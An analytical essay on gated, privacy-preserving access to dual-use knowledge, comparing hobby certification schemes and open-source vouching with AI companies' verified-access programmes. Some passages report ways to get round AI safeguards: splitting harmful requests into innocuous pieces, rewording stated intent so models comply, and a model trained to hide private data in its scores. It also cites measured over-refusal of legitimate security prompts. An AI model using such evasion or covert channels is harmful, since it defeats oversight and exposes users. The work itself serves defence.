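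In PACT, an "anchor" is an organisation that already knows a user and can give them endorsements, such as a service they pay for or one that has verified their phone number. A "moderator" controls access to one or more websites and decides which anchors to trust. The user's browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential issued by the moderator, which the moderator updates at each visit. The moderator can increase the user's access for good behaviour, reduce it for suspicious behaviour, or cut them off by not returning an updated credential.

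The moderator learns that the endorsement came from one of the anchors it trusts, but not which one. This protects the newcomer's privacy, since an anchor's name can reveal something about them, for example if it is a clinic or a political organisation. But it also means that every newcomer has to start with the same access, which Mozilla says would in practice be set to suit the weakest anchor. If an AI company accepted endorsements from both the Tripoli Rocketry Association and an easy online quiz, a flyer with a Level 3 certificate would start with the same access as someone who passed the quiz. To give the flyer more, the company would have to ask for a Tripoli endorsement specifically, and would then know that the user was a Tripoli member.

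A moderator also can't see which anchor endorsed a particular abusive user. Mozilla proposes combining encrypted reports from many users, so that the moderator learns how much abuse came through each anchor but not which users it endorsed. Anchors would then have a reason to vouch carefully, because the moderator could stop trusting those that didn't.

PACT is still a sketch, and Mozilla says it needs rigorous security and privacy analysis. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier turned the idea into an IETF draft in July, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026). The companion *MoLE Protocols* (2026) specifies two kinds of endorsement and three kinds of credential. The architecture treats access based on group membership as a secondary goal and leaves out complicated rules that combine several qualifications. An AI company could borrow much of the cryptography but would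 have to work out the rules for qualifications itself.

### Credentials for being a person and for having expertise

A personhood credential proves only that its holder is a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a defence against AI systems that pose as crowds of people online. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, after checking them partly offline, such as by inspecting a physical document. The issuer might be a government that offers a credential to everybody with a tax number.

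The one-person limit would be useful to an AI company because a banned user couldn't simply open another account. It doesn't help the company judge who should have restricted biology help, since a poisoner could also prove they are a real person. Adler and colleagues argued for the general idea rather than a particular design, and they warned about unequal access to services and the power issuers would gain.

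Proving expertise is harder, particularly for people without a certificate or an employer to vouch for them. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes Privately Inferred Credentials, which use a language model to judge expertise from a person's private records. The user lets a program log in to accounts such as a bank or an online shop. The program runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The model reads the records there and writes a judgement, such as a score for experience with electronics. The verifier gets the signed judgement and a list of the sources, but not the records.

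The prototype worked with financial, health, email and code data. The main test used real Amazon purchase histories to score people's knowledge of electronics from 0 to 10. No true scores existed, so Breckenridge and colleagues compared the small open model they tested with three leading models, whose scores differed from one another by one or two points. The small model's score was on average 0.45 points from the nearest of the three.

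They then looked for purchases that would mislead the model. Spending an extra $20 raised the average error to 1.24 points, and spending $100 raised it to 1.75. The attack pushed scores away from the reference in any direction, so we can't tell exactly what a fake expert would pay for a higher score. The attack was also fairly simple, and a better one might do more damage for the same money. If an extra point cost about $50, that would be tolerable on a product-review site but a poor barrier to dangerous biological know-how.

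A dishonest verifier could also supply a model that hides private facts in the score. In one test, the researchers trained a model to make the last digit of a score out of 100 depend on the user's gender, and they could recover the gender at least 97% of the time. When they required the score to stay close to the honest one, that rate fell to 55–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A credential with a written explanation would leave much more room for hidden messages than one with only a score.

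This approach could help the home experimenters whom the biology programmes turn away for lack of an affiliation. Someone with years of suitable purchases and a university transcript could show experience without joining an organisation. But a high score, like a certificate, would be little evidence of intent.

### How an anonymous holder can still be found

Proving a rare qualification shows that the holder belongs to a small group. Cryptographers use the term "anonymity set" for the people among whom a holder can't be told apart. In an invented example, 10,000 people hold a biosafety certificate, one in 50 of them works with a particular family of viruses, and one in 20 lives in a particular country. If these facts are independent, a holder who proves all three is one of about ten people, and their colleagues could probably guess which. A verifier can reduce this problem by asking only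 for the facts it needs. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that software could also block the use of a credential until enough other people hold the same kind.

Timing, network addresses and payment details can also reveal who someone is. If a device fetches an endorsement and uses it a second later, the issuer and verifier may be able to link the two events by comparing times. A network address may identify a household, and a credit card usually identifies its owner. Anthropic and OpenAI both require a paid account for individual cybersecurity access, so an anonymous credential attached to such an account would hide very little.

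Even without any of these, the user's own words may be enough to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents with web access a summary of what a person had written and asked them to identify that person. One test used partially redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of interviews in which scientists described how they used AI in their work. The agent correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists it tried, as far as the researchers could verify by hand. It named two others wrongly and gave no answer for the rest.

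In a larger test, they removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News. The agent identified 226 of the users (67%) and misidentified 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, and Lermen and colleagues point out that people who try to stay anonymous would be harder to identify. But a scientist who asks an assistant for help with unpublished research may reveal as much as the scientists in the interviews did.

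Lermen and colleagues also matched pieces of writing by the same person, such as the earlier and later halves of one user's Reddit history. In the best case, their method found 68% of the matches when they tuned it so that 90% of its answers were right. An AI company could in principle use this technique to reconnect conversations that the cryptography had kept apart. Users would have to trust the company either to delete the conversations soon or not to try this.

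### What the company can no longer check

Strong anonymity removes some of the tools that companies use against misuse. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a draft about automated visitors to websites, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) write that their system doesn't support lists of particular visitors to admit or block, or audits of a visitor's past behaviour. The same reasoning applies to people. A company can't put someone on a deny list if it can't recognise them, and after an attack it can't retrieve everything the attacker had asked.

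The most serious loss is the ability to detect harm that builds up over many requests. If an attacker splits a harmful request into ordinary-looking questions, as Wybitul described, and nothing links them, the company can't tell that they came from the same person. Cloudflare describes the same difficulty with attacks on websites, where a pattern may emerge only across many requests and blocking someone over a single request is risky.

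The hidden balance in ACT helps a little. A company could give each holder 100 credits a week and deduct 1 credit for an ordinary question and 20 for a borderline one. Five borderline questions would use up the week's credits, even though the company never learned that one person had asked all five. But the balance reflects only the total deducted, so twenty ordinary-looking questions would use 20 credits whether or not they fit together into a plan. A vaccine researcher with a legitimate reason to ask borderline questions would also run out of credits as fast as an attacker.

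Holders can also lend or sell their access. One-time markers stop two people from using the same credential, but a holder can still enter somebody else's questions. If users are fully anonymous, the company has no individual records that would let it notice a change in a holder's questions.

Misusers can make more requests if they collect several endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues give the total as *X* × *E*, where *X* is the number of requests a misuser can make before losing a credential and *E* is the number of endorsements they hold. Someone with four endorsements who could make 50 requests on each could make 200 in all. Issuers therefore have to limit how many endorsements they give one person, and this limit is harder to maintain when a company trusts many issuers.

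### Compromises

A company can allow some linkability or limit the harm an unlinkable user can do. Its choice determines what it learns and how it can respond to misuse.

| Arrangement | What the company learns | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fully unlinkable use | Somebody qualified sent this request | Refuse the request |
| Capped number of uses | The sender is also still under the cap | Limit how much any one holder gets |
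| Hidden balance | The sender can also afford the request | Charge more, or refuse the refund |
| Fixed pseudonym for each service | Which requests came from the same unnamed person | Review that person's history and ban them |
| Anonymous blocklist | The sender isn't somebody it has blocked | Block later requests from a misuser |

Caps can work without the company issuing a new credential after each use. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, describe an older method called *k*-times anonymous authentication. For each request, the holder's device calculates a marker from three inputs:

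*marker* = *F*(*period*, *count*, *secret*)

Here *F* is a function whose results look random to anyone without the secret. The device also proves, in zero knowledge, that the secret belongs to a valid credential and that the count is below the cap. With a cap of 20 requests a day, a holder can make only 20 different markers for that day. A 21st request would have to repeat one, and the company would refuse it. The next day's markers are unconnected to the old ones.

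These proofs can be slow to check at a busy service. STAR moves the work into a trusted execution environment on the company's servers, and its prototype handled about 13,900 requests a second on each processor core. Users then have to trust the hardware to hide their identity, but Breckenridge and colleagues cite several successful attacks on this kind of hardware, including one that extracted the keys it uses to prove what software it is running.

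A cap on requests suits websites better than AI assistants. A bot harms a website mainly by making far more requests than a person could, but a single answer from an AI model might contain the missing step in an attack. A cap could still slow down an attacker who needs weeks of troubleshooting, but it would have to allow enough requests for an honest researcher, who may need just as much help.

A fixed pseudonym gives the company much more evidence. In the system that Adler and colleagues propose, each holder has one pseudonym at each service. For example, the holder's device could calculate the pseudonym from a secret and the service's name, then prove that the calculation was correct. The company would recognise a returning user but couldn't link their pseudonym to the one they use at another company, even with the issuer's help. It could read a month of a user's questions together, raise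 a reliable user's limits, and stop a banned misuser from returning under a new name.

Neither the issuer nor the company can trace one of these pseudonyms to its owner the way Ofcom can trace a British call sign, so the company could ban an attacker but couldn't give the police a name from the credential alone. The longer someone uses one pseudonym, the more text accumulates under it for the kind of search Lermen and colleagues ran.

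Changing the pseudonym at intervals would limit this. Rescorla and Barnes tie each marker to a website and a time period, to stop anyone from redeeming an endorsement twice in the same period. A company that used a monthly marker as a pseudonym could study up to a month of a user's requests together. But bans would lapse at the end of each month unless the company had another way to enforce them, and good users would lose the reputation they had built.

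The last option is to block a misuser without tracking everyone else. A company can do this by refusing an ACT refund, and it learns nothing about the person it cuts off. But it has to decide immediately. If it discovers three weeks later that an answer helped an attacker, the attacker may have replaced the credential hundreds of times, and the company can't tell which current credential is theirs.

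Nymble, an older system that Akama and colleagues mention, lets a service decide somewhat later. After reporting a bad request, the service can recognise the same user's further requests for a limited time, while the earlier ones stay unlinkable. This depends on outside authorities that promise not to pool their records with the service. If they broke that promise, they could identify every user, including those who had done nothing wrong.

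## What the gates have in common and where they fail

The table compares the four hobbies' gates with the AI companies' cybersecurity programmes, which are more developed than their biology programmes.

| | High-power rocketry | Amateur radio (US) | Amateur fusion | Home chemistry | AI cybersecurity programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the gate controls | Larger motors and club launches | Transmitting | Recognition and experts' sustained attention | Forum: experts' help. British licence: buying certain chemicals | Full help with dual-use work |
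| Evidence | Witnessed flight, plus an exam at Level 2 and a design review at Level 3 | Multiple-choice exam | Photographs and readings, plus neutron counts for the higher club | Forum: references and signs of prior reading. Licence: stated need, criminal and health checks | Individuals: ID and a description of their work. Organisations: also accreditation, certificates or past results |
| Who vouches, and their risk | Witnesses, who can lose membership for lying | Three examiners, who can lose accreditation | Established members, who risk only their reputation | Forum: nobody. Licence: a countersigner | Individuals: nobody. Teams: the employer, which can lose its access |
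| Identity disclosed | Name and level, on Tripoli's public list | Name and postal address, in a public register | Real name, beside every post | Forum: a pseudonym. Licence: full identity, to the state | Government ID and session records, to the company |
| How access ends | Refusal at the launch, or loss of membership | FCC proceedings, which can take years | Removal from the list, though the archive stays open | Forum: exclusion by moderators. Licence: suspension or revocation | The company's decision, at any time |
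| Main danger | Accidents | Interference | False claims of fusion | Forum: accidents and a bad reputation. Licence: deliberate attacks | Deliberate misuse |

Rocketry and fusion clubs ask for evidence that is hard to fake. Rocketry witnesses and radio examiners share some of the consequences if they pass the wrong person, and newcomers to rocketry and fusion learn something during the check. AI companies mostly check identity and affiliation. This makes users accountable, since a company can ban them and tell the police who they are, but the company learns little about their competence.

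### Evidence that is costly to fake

A gate can separate honest people from impostors if faking the evidence costs more than access is worth. Suppose that an honest newcomer values access at *v* and spends *c* in money and effort to get it, while an impostor values it at *V* and would have to spend *C*. The gate admits the newcomer and deters the impostor when

*c* < *v* and *C* > *V*

In a hypothetical example, an honest flyer values Level 3 at $3,000 and spends $2,000 earning it. Someone who can't build rockets values the title just as highly, but would have to pay an expert $10,000 to do the work secretly and coach them through two advisers' questions, so only the honest flyer has a reason to apply.

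The condition fails for a skilled attacker, who doesn't have to fake anything and so faces the same *c* as everyone else. The effort of earning a hobby certificate won't deter someone to whom the attack is worth millions. Hard-to-fake evidence therefore works well for screening out incompetent people and boasters, but poorly for stopping skilled people who intend harm.

An identity check is also fairly hard to fake, but it establishes accountability rather than skill. OpenAI explains that its conditions for biology access help it to recognise "credible, well-governed life-sciences users". A user in a well-governed laboratory answers to somebody for their conduct, but may still have poor practical skills.

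Anthropic's Red Team tier is an exception because Anthropic asks applicants for certificates or published discoveries, which show competence. Amateur radio is an exception among the hobbies because a candidate can pass the exam largely from memory. That exam is good enough partly because other people hear a bad operator almost at once, and the interference stops when the transmitter is turned off. A gate can be easy to pass if people notice misuse quickly and can undo the harm, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen.

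### How AI made some evidence cheap

Open-source programmers, many of them volunteers, have recently seen a form of evidence that once took effort become easy to produce. Anyone may read, change and share open-source software, but an outsider who wants to change the official version sends a pull request to the maintainers, who run the project and decide what to accept. In the documentation copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto writes that for more than 20 years the effort of understanding the code and writing a change kept out many poor contributions. AI tools now let people produce a plausible change without understanding the code. GitHub, which hosts the code for many projects, says in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that checking a change still takes a person about as long as it ever did.

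In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 294 popular projects. They used data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025, then compared the forecast with what happened. Pull requests rose to 7% above the forecast. Maintainers accepted about 41% of pull requests from people who contributed to a project only once, 18% below the expected rate of about 50%.

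The study had no comparison group and no way to tell who had used AI, so other changes in 2025 may explain part of the fall. Maintainers may also have become more suspicious of strangers and so turned away some good newcomers.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for contributions that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. It found 1,786, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total. The true number is probably higher, since many maintainers presumably reject such work without labelling it. Some labels may also be unfair, because maintainers usually gave no reason and some of those who did relied on intuition.

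AI companies' own checks have the same weakness. A research article or a report on a past security test used to be good evidence that its author could do the work, but an applicant can now get a model to draft either. A witnessed rocket flight is still good evidence because the candidate has to bring a real rocket and explain it in person.

### Teaching during the check

Some checks make the applicant better at the work. Level 3 advisers comment on a rocket's drawings before the applicant builds anything. On fusor.net, members asked about a 14-year-old's neutron counts, and he later found the faulty wire that caused them. The examiners also learn how the applicant responds to correction.

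Open-source projects have long trained newcomers in this way. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes how code review teaches contributors a project's conventions and shows maintainers whether a contributor has good judgement and responds to criticism. AI help can interfere with both kinds of learning. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to be able to tell from a contribution what its author had found confusing, but "now these gaps are smeared by LLM."

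Teaching can happen after people pass the gate. Radio examiners mark the exam without explaining anything, and new hams learn from other operators once they are on the air. But newcomers to AI companies' programmes have no comparable group to join. They learn nothing from an identity check, and OpenAI won't tell rejected applicants which part of the check they failed.

### What vouchers risk

A recommendation is worth more if a mistake would hurt the person who makes it. Rocketry witnesses may stand on the same field as the people they certify, and radio examiners share frequencies with the people they pass. Formal penalties are weaker. The penalty in rocketry covers only lying, and many online systems have none.

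Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *RepuLink*, observe that conventional reputation systems pass trust forward from an endorser to a newcomer without holding the endorser accountable. Their system also passes rewards and penalties back. To see how this could change behaviour, suppose that an endorser gains 1 point when a newcomer behaves well and loses 10 when one behaves badly (both figures are invented). If *p* is the chance of bad behaviour, vouching pays only when

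(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 10

so *p* must be below 1 in 11. A larger penalty would make endorsers more careful, but it would also discourage them from vouching for anyone except close friends.

In the AI programmes, a client who recommends a bad security firm risks nothing. OpenAI's biology terms put the most at stake, because an institution may have to cover OpenAI's costs after misuse. That gives a university a good reason to supervise its researchers.

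### The XZ Utils backdoor

A patient impostor can provide the required evidence and also get someone to vouch for them. XZ Utils is free file-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how somebody took advantage of him.

In October 2021, a person using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. Others followed, and Collin accepted the first of them in February 2022. That April, someone called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. Soon after, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone was still maintaining a related program.

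In June, Collin said he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that this was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy and asked why Collin didn't hand part of the work to someone else. By the end of the month, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Six months later, Tan could change the official code directly. Tan published a release in March 2023 and began to receive bug reports. In February 2024, almost 28 months after the first contribution, Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control of other people's computers. Messages under unfamiliar names then appeared again, this time urging Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the altered software. Andres Freund, a programmer outside the project, found the backdoor and warned the public on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora,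 another version of Linux.

Cox thinks someone probably invented Kumar and Ens to pressure Collin, since many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else, even in leaked data. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research blog, also treats Tan, Kumar and Ens as parts of one campaign. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, from the Linux Foundation's branch LF Decentralized Trust, calls Tan a fictitious developer and "most likely a state actor", but nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

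Tan's early contributions were evidence that took effort to produce, and as far as anyone can tell they were genuine. Tan did skilled work for about two years, which would be far too much work for a hobbyist's title but not much for secret access to computers around the world. Collin also had a lot at stake, because he had designed the file format with help from others and his name was on the project. A stake gives someone vouching for a newcomer a reason to look carefully, but Collin was ill, short of time and largely alone.

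Rocketry has two protections that XZ Utils lacked. A Level 3 candidate needs approval from two advisers, so one exhausted person can't decide alone. The range safety officer also inspects a Level 3 flyer's rocket before every launch, no matter how many successful flights the flyer has had. In XZ Utils, Tan's promotion gave them more access and removed much of the scrutiny of their work. AI companies do better on the second point because they keep monitoring people they have verified.

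The case doesn't prove that graduated trust is useless. According to Cox, it appears to be the first serious known attack of this kind on widely used open-source software, and many maintainers have earned their positions the same way without betraying anyone. But the share of maintainers who are impostors is uncertain, because an impostor who was never caught would look like a good maintainer.

### One person posing as many

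In a Sybil attack, one person controls several identities and passes them off as different people. Kumar and Ens were probably an example. They made it look as if a frustrated community wanted Tan promoted, when it may have been only one attacker. Any gate that counts supporters has this weakness. If a forum promotes members who have five endorsements, someone with six accounts can use five of them to endorse the sixth.

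Invitation chains limit the attack because each newcomer needs an invitation from an existing member, and the community records who invited whom. A fake account can still invite others, so the chain doesn't cap the number of fakes. If every new account can invite two more, one fake becomes 63 after five rounds (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). But all 63 descend from one invitation by an honest member, so moderators who catch a few can trace the rest and remove the whole branch. Until then, they can give the branch no more say than a single member.

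An attacker's influence then depends mainly on how many honest members they can deceive, since opening more accounts adds little. Delays also help, because if members had to wait a year before inviting anyone, those five rounds would take at least five years.

An invitation chain would probably have exposed Kumar and Ens, because no known member had invited them. It would have been much less effective against Tan, who needed only one identity and earned Collin's trust through real work.

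Meeting in person also makes Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, difficult. A flyer can't easily attend the same launch as two people, and radio examiners look at photo ID. AI companies' identity checks help for the same reason, since someone who needs a passport for each account will struggle to open fifty. A government ID therefore protects better against Sybil attacks and returning banned users than a successful rocket flight would.

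Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already vouch for one another. According to LF Decentralized Trust, each needs two others to sign their cryptographic key, which people use to check that a message came from that developer. The record of who signed for whom has to be public for the system to work, and somebody has to maintain it by hand. After the XZ attack, the head of the Linux Foundation asked for a replacement that would show that a developer is a real person with real working relationships, without a central database of identities.

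*Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), the summary of a talk at a Linux developers' conference in Prague that October, proposes building the replacement from anonymous credentials. These would let developers keep their relationships private and make it much harder to invent supporters. However, a government could employ several real people to play Tan, Kumar and Ens, and each would pass a test of personhood.

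### Vouching tools in open source

Hashimoto released Vouch in February 2026 and uses it for Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer. The It's FOSS article *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains how it works. Newcomers introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute. A maintainer can then add them to a list, and the software can automatically close pull requests from anyone not on it. Maintainers can also "denounce" people who abuse the privilege, which blocks them.

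People on the list can't vouch for others, so an attacker would have to deceive a maintainer once for each fake account. Maintainers also bear some of the consequences of their decisions, because they have to read whatever the newcomer sends. But an introduction takes very little effort to write, and a language model can produce a charming one in seconds. Hashimoto seems to accept this, since he designed the tool mainly to stop careless strangers. Getting onto the list only lets someone propose changes, and a maintainer still reviews each one, so an impostor couldn't get code into the software just by making a good impression.

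The figures on slop suggest that a gate before the first contribution is better than one that blocks known offenders. Raskin and colleagues traced their 1,786 contributions to 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had sent one. Banning every account from all projects after its first offence would have prevented at most 712 of the contributions, or 40%. This supports the idea behind Vouch but doesn't show that it works in practice. Hashimoto calls the system experimental and gives no before-and-after figures for Ghostty.

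GitHub has introduced a milder gate that lets a project limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Maintainers can exempt people they trust. A newcomer with one good idea can still submit it without knowing anybody. The limit is less useful when a thousand strangers each send one bad contribution.

Many programmers would rather judge the work than the person. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 73% of 229 respondents said they were likely to tighten automated tests, and 67% were likely to check that contributors understood their own changes. Only 39% were likely to require a verified identity or an endorsement. The effort involved may partly explain the difference, since the researchers rated identity and endorsement among the most laborious options. The respondents were also thinking mostly about poor work, while AI companies worry more about malicious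 users, who may do excellent work.

Vouch can also read other projects' lists, so someone trusted in one project gains access to another. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, the programmer rosslazer describes combining the public lists into a score for each person. A vouch from a popular project counts more, and rosslazer hoped projects would use the scores to approve people automatically.

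A maintainer who vouched for someone after a polite introduction doesn't know whether that person should have access to security software, so using the endorsement to decide that would give it a meaning the maintainer never intended. *Six degrees of separation* (neilbrown, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, objects that "trust is not transitive". People trust one friend about food and another about music, but trusting a friend about either is little reason to trust that friend's other friends. Shared lists of denounced users have a similar problem, because one maintainer's grudge could count against a person in other projects.

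Certifications transfer more reliably between rocketry clubs because Tripoli and the National Association of Rocketry test nearly the same skill in nearly the same way. For the same reason, an AI company could reasonably accept another company's identity check. It would be much less reasonable to accept a good reputation in programming as a qualification for access to restricted biology.

### People the gates exclude

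Gates can exclude people for reasons unrelated to danger, such as age. Rocketry clubs require members to be at least 18 for an ordinary certificate but let younger people fly under supervision. OpenAI also requires individual cybersecurity applicants to be at least 18 but has no supervised route for younger applicants. Fusor.net has no minimum age, and many of its best-known builders were teenagers.

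Access also depends on where people live and what they can pay. Wasson's family drives nearly four hours to launch rockets, and The Rocketry Forum refused a Canadian who certified other flyers. Radio examiners have largely solved the travel problem with remote exams. AI companies don't need applicants to travel, but OpenAI approves accounts only in some regions, and Anthropic doesn't offer its cybersecurity programme on free accounts.

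Vouching has the added problem that it depends on who knows whom. Robles and German warn that people tend to form relationships with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. If maintainers choose who may contribute, they may choose people who resemble them, and the next generation of maintainers will come from that group. Robles and German found several examples of restricted access among the policies of 209 projects, but they didn't test this well-founded worry by measuring who got in.

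The imbalance between men and women in open source makes the worry more serious. Of the 229 people who answered the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 197 (86%) identified as men. The survey wasn't a random sample, and it can't show that gates caused the imbalance. But if most maintainers are men who know mostly other men, requiring a maintainer's approval for newcomers could prolong the imbalance.

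An exam with a published pass mark, like amateur radio's, is fairer to strangers but uses less information. An examiner who may consider only the score must ignore a bad feeling about the candidate, whether it comes from prejudice or from something the candidate said.

Gates can also protect the people already inside. American amateur radio's incentive licensing reserved frequencies for the higher licence classes, and some members of The Rocketry Forum complained that its closed area would create an elite. In open source, a user who needed an unusual feature could once write it and offer the finished code. Robles and German point out that in a closed project the user can only report the need and hope that the maintainers share it. One of their examples is OpenAI's programming tool Codex, which accepts outside code only by invitation. Verified access could similarly favour established security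 firms, which can apply for the strongest tools while independent rivals have to use weaker ones.

### When an open gate ends in a ban

The reply to these objections is that a community that refuses any gate may end up excluding everyone. For six years the volunteer-run project cURL paid people who reported security flaws in its software. Then AI-generated reports arrived, and the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to Afroz and colleagues. The project stopped paying in January 2026, so careful researchers lost their reward along with people who sent nonsense. A mentor in the same study reported blocking contributors for the first time in their organisation's ten years.

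Ladybird, which is developing a web browser, no longer accepts pull requests from the public. Ghostty's requirement that newcomers introduce themselves is less strict. The rocketry clubs made a similar judgment in 2009, when they urged sellers to keep checking certificates after the federal permit requirement had ended.

Closing a project saves its maintainers time now but turns away beginners who might have replaced them in a few years, which Afroz and colleagues call a "rigidity trap". Robles and German agree about the danger but don't recommend reopening projects, because reviewing and integrating outsiders' code can now take maintainers more effort than having an AI agent write the same change. They want projects to recruit future maintainers deliberately, which requires someone to find time to teach.

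Communities that allow open access don't always end up restricting it. Fusor.net can keep its archive open partly because people who only read it don't take up the experts' time. At cURL, by contrast, someone had to examine every report in case it was real.

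## A worked design for graduated access to an assistant

Suppose a rocketry association gives every Level 2 flyer an anonymous credential, and an AI company's assistant gives more help to anyone who proves they hold one. Nobody runs such a scheme, but we can design one on paper and look for ways to break it.

### Three kinds of help

The company sorts requests by the kind of help the user wants:

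1. Everyone can get theory and general safety advice, such as what keeps a rocket stable, what the regulations require and how recovery systems usually fail.
2. Credential holders can also get a review of their own project. They might upload drawings and a flight simulation and ask what is likely to go wrong, or describe a bad flight and ask why it happened.
3. Nobody gets help with weapons.

The assistant warns anyone whose plan could hurt somebody, whether or not they have a credential. Reviews cover only rockets with factory-made motors, because Level 2 doesn't test whether a flyer can make a motor safely. Some users will get their own rocket reviewed as theory by presenting it as a textbook example, which is tolerable in rocketry.

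The hobby already bans dangerous payloads, and flyers who follow NAR's *High Power Rocket Safety Code* also promise not to launch at targets. The company should apply its own weapons ban to the technical content of a request, whatever purpose the user gives. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives an example in which three leading models refused one prompt but complied with another that asked for the same actions with a different stated intent.

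For similar reasons, a flyer shouldn't prove their certificate by typing it into the chat. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said they were authorised, and 11.6% of the rest. Refusals fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the claim and kept the task the same, which suggests the claim itself raised refusals, though students may also have mentioned authorisation mostly when a task looked suspicious. Newer models may do better, but they still can't check a typed claim. In this scheme the credential goes to the company's server, which sends the model instructions on what kind of help it may give.

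The company could then make the model trust the user more. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered this trust in six open models by adjusting the models' internal activity. They suggest setting it high for a verified user and low for web pages. But the adjustment affects the model's behavior across many subjects. Lowering trust cut one model's score for carrying out harmful tasks from 25.5% to 11.2%, and raising it made most of the models more likely to do harm. A Level 2 certificate is a good reason to believe what someone says about parachutes, but it doesn't justify helping them with a weapon. It would be safer to leave the model's general trust unchanged and allow more detail in one kind of answer. Yuan and colleagues already train models to limit detail, so a company could set one limit for the public and a higher one for reviews.

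### One flyer's conversation

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes blind-signed tokens that would show a website that a real person vouches for each visitor. The rocketry scheme can use nearly the same exchange, with the association as the issuer. Here is how it would work for an imaginary flyer called Ana:

1. Ana passes the online exam and flies her rocket in front of unrelated witnesses, as NAR's *Level 2 HPR Certification Procedures* require. The association records her name and level, as it does today.
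2. At the start of each month, her phone asks the association for tokens. The association checks that she has paid her dues and signs 20 of them without seeing their contents.
3. A week later, Ana asks the assistant why rockets turn into the wind. This is theory, so she doesn't need a token.
4. She uploads her drawings and asks whether the parachute is likely to tangle. The assistant replies that it needs a Level 2 credential for this, and her phone sends a token.
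5. The company checks that the token is valid and unused, then allows reviews until the conversation ends.

The association changes its signing key every month, and old tokens expire with the old key. A flyer who stops paying dues therefore loses access within a month, and nobody has to publish a list of cancelled credentials. At a launch, range staff from the Tripoli Rocketry Association can ask flyers for proof of membership and certification. Ana's token proves the same two things without revealing her name.

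| | What it learns | What the exchange hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Ana's name and level, and when she collected tokens | Whether she used them, and what she asked |
| AI company | Somebody with a current Level 2 certificate sent these drawings and questions, from this network address | Her name, and whether she also sent last week's questions |
| Her internet provider | Her connection contacted the association and later the AI company | What she asked, and whether she spent a token |

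Ana's phone collects tokens well before she needs them, so the association and the company can't easily identify her by comparing when tokens were issued and used. A dishonest association might still try to mark her tokens by signing them with a key it used for nobody else. Porcelli prevents this by having the user's software accept only the key published for everyone.

Ana's drawings are a bigger risk to her privacy. If other flyers have posted photographs of her rocket, anyone with the drawings could probably work out whose it is. The company would also have to sell access without linking her bank card to the conversation.

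### When the gate is worth having

Every figure in this calculation is invented. Suppose 100,000 people ask for a project review and 10 of them are malicious. The gate admits 60% of the honest people and 20% of the malicious ones.

| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 59,994 | 2 |
| Refused | 39,996 | 8 |

Let *H* be the average harm from giving a review to one malicious person, and *h* the harm from refusing one to an honest person. Both count only what the review adds, since everybody gets the theory. Compared with answering everyone, the gate pays when

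8*H* > 39,996*h*

so *H* must be about 5,000 times *h*. If refusing an honest flyer wastes $20 of their time, a review has to add at least $100,000 of harm, on average, for each malicious person who gets one. The average includes the many who would never have managed an attack.

The company could also refuse everyone. This would stop the last two malicious people but turn away another 59,994 honest ones, so it beats the gate only when 2*H* > 59,994*h*, which means *H* must be more than about 30,000 times *h*. The gate is the best of the three policies only when the ratio is between about 5,000 and 30,000. The company should answer everybody below that range, as it does with theory, and nobody above it, as it does with weapons.

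Admitting more honest people improves the gate far more than stopping the last two attackers. If the gate admitted 95% of honest people and still stopped eight of the ten malicious ones, the break-even ratio would fall from 5,000 to about 625. Stopping all ten while still refusing 40% of honest people would lower it only to about 4,000. Admitting 60% of honest people is probably a generous assumption for rocketry, because many people who want help with a rocket have never certified. If the gate admitted only 10%, the ratio would be about 11,250.

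### When refused users have another model

People whom the gate refuses may turn to an open-weight model. Suppose it gives equally good reviews, and that a share *s* of the refused attackers and a share *t* of the refused honest people switch to it. The gate then prevents less harm, but it also does less harm to honest people. The break-even ratio becomes

5,000 × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *s*)

| Attackers who switch | Honest people who switch | Break-even ratio |
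|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5,000 |
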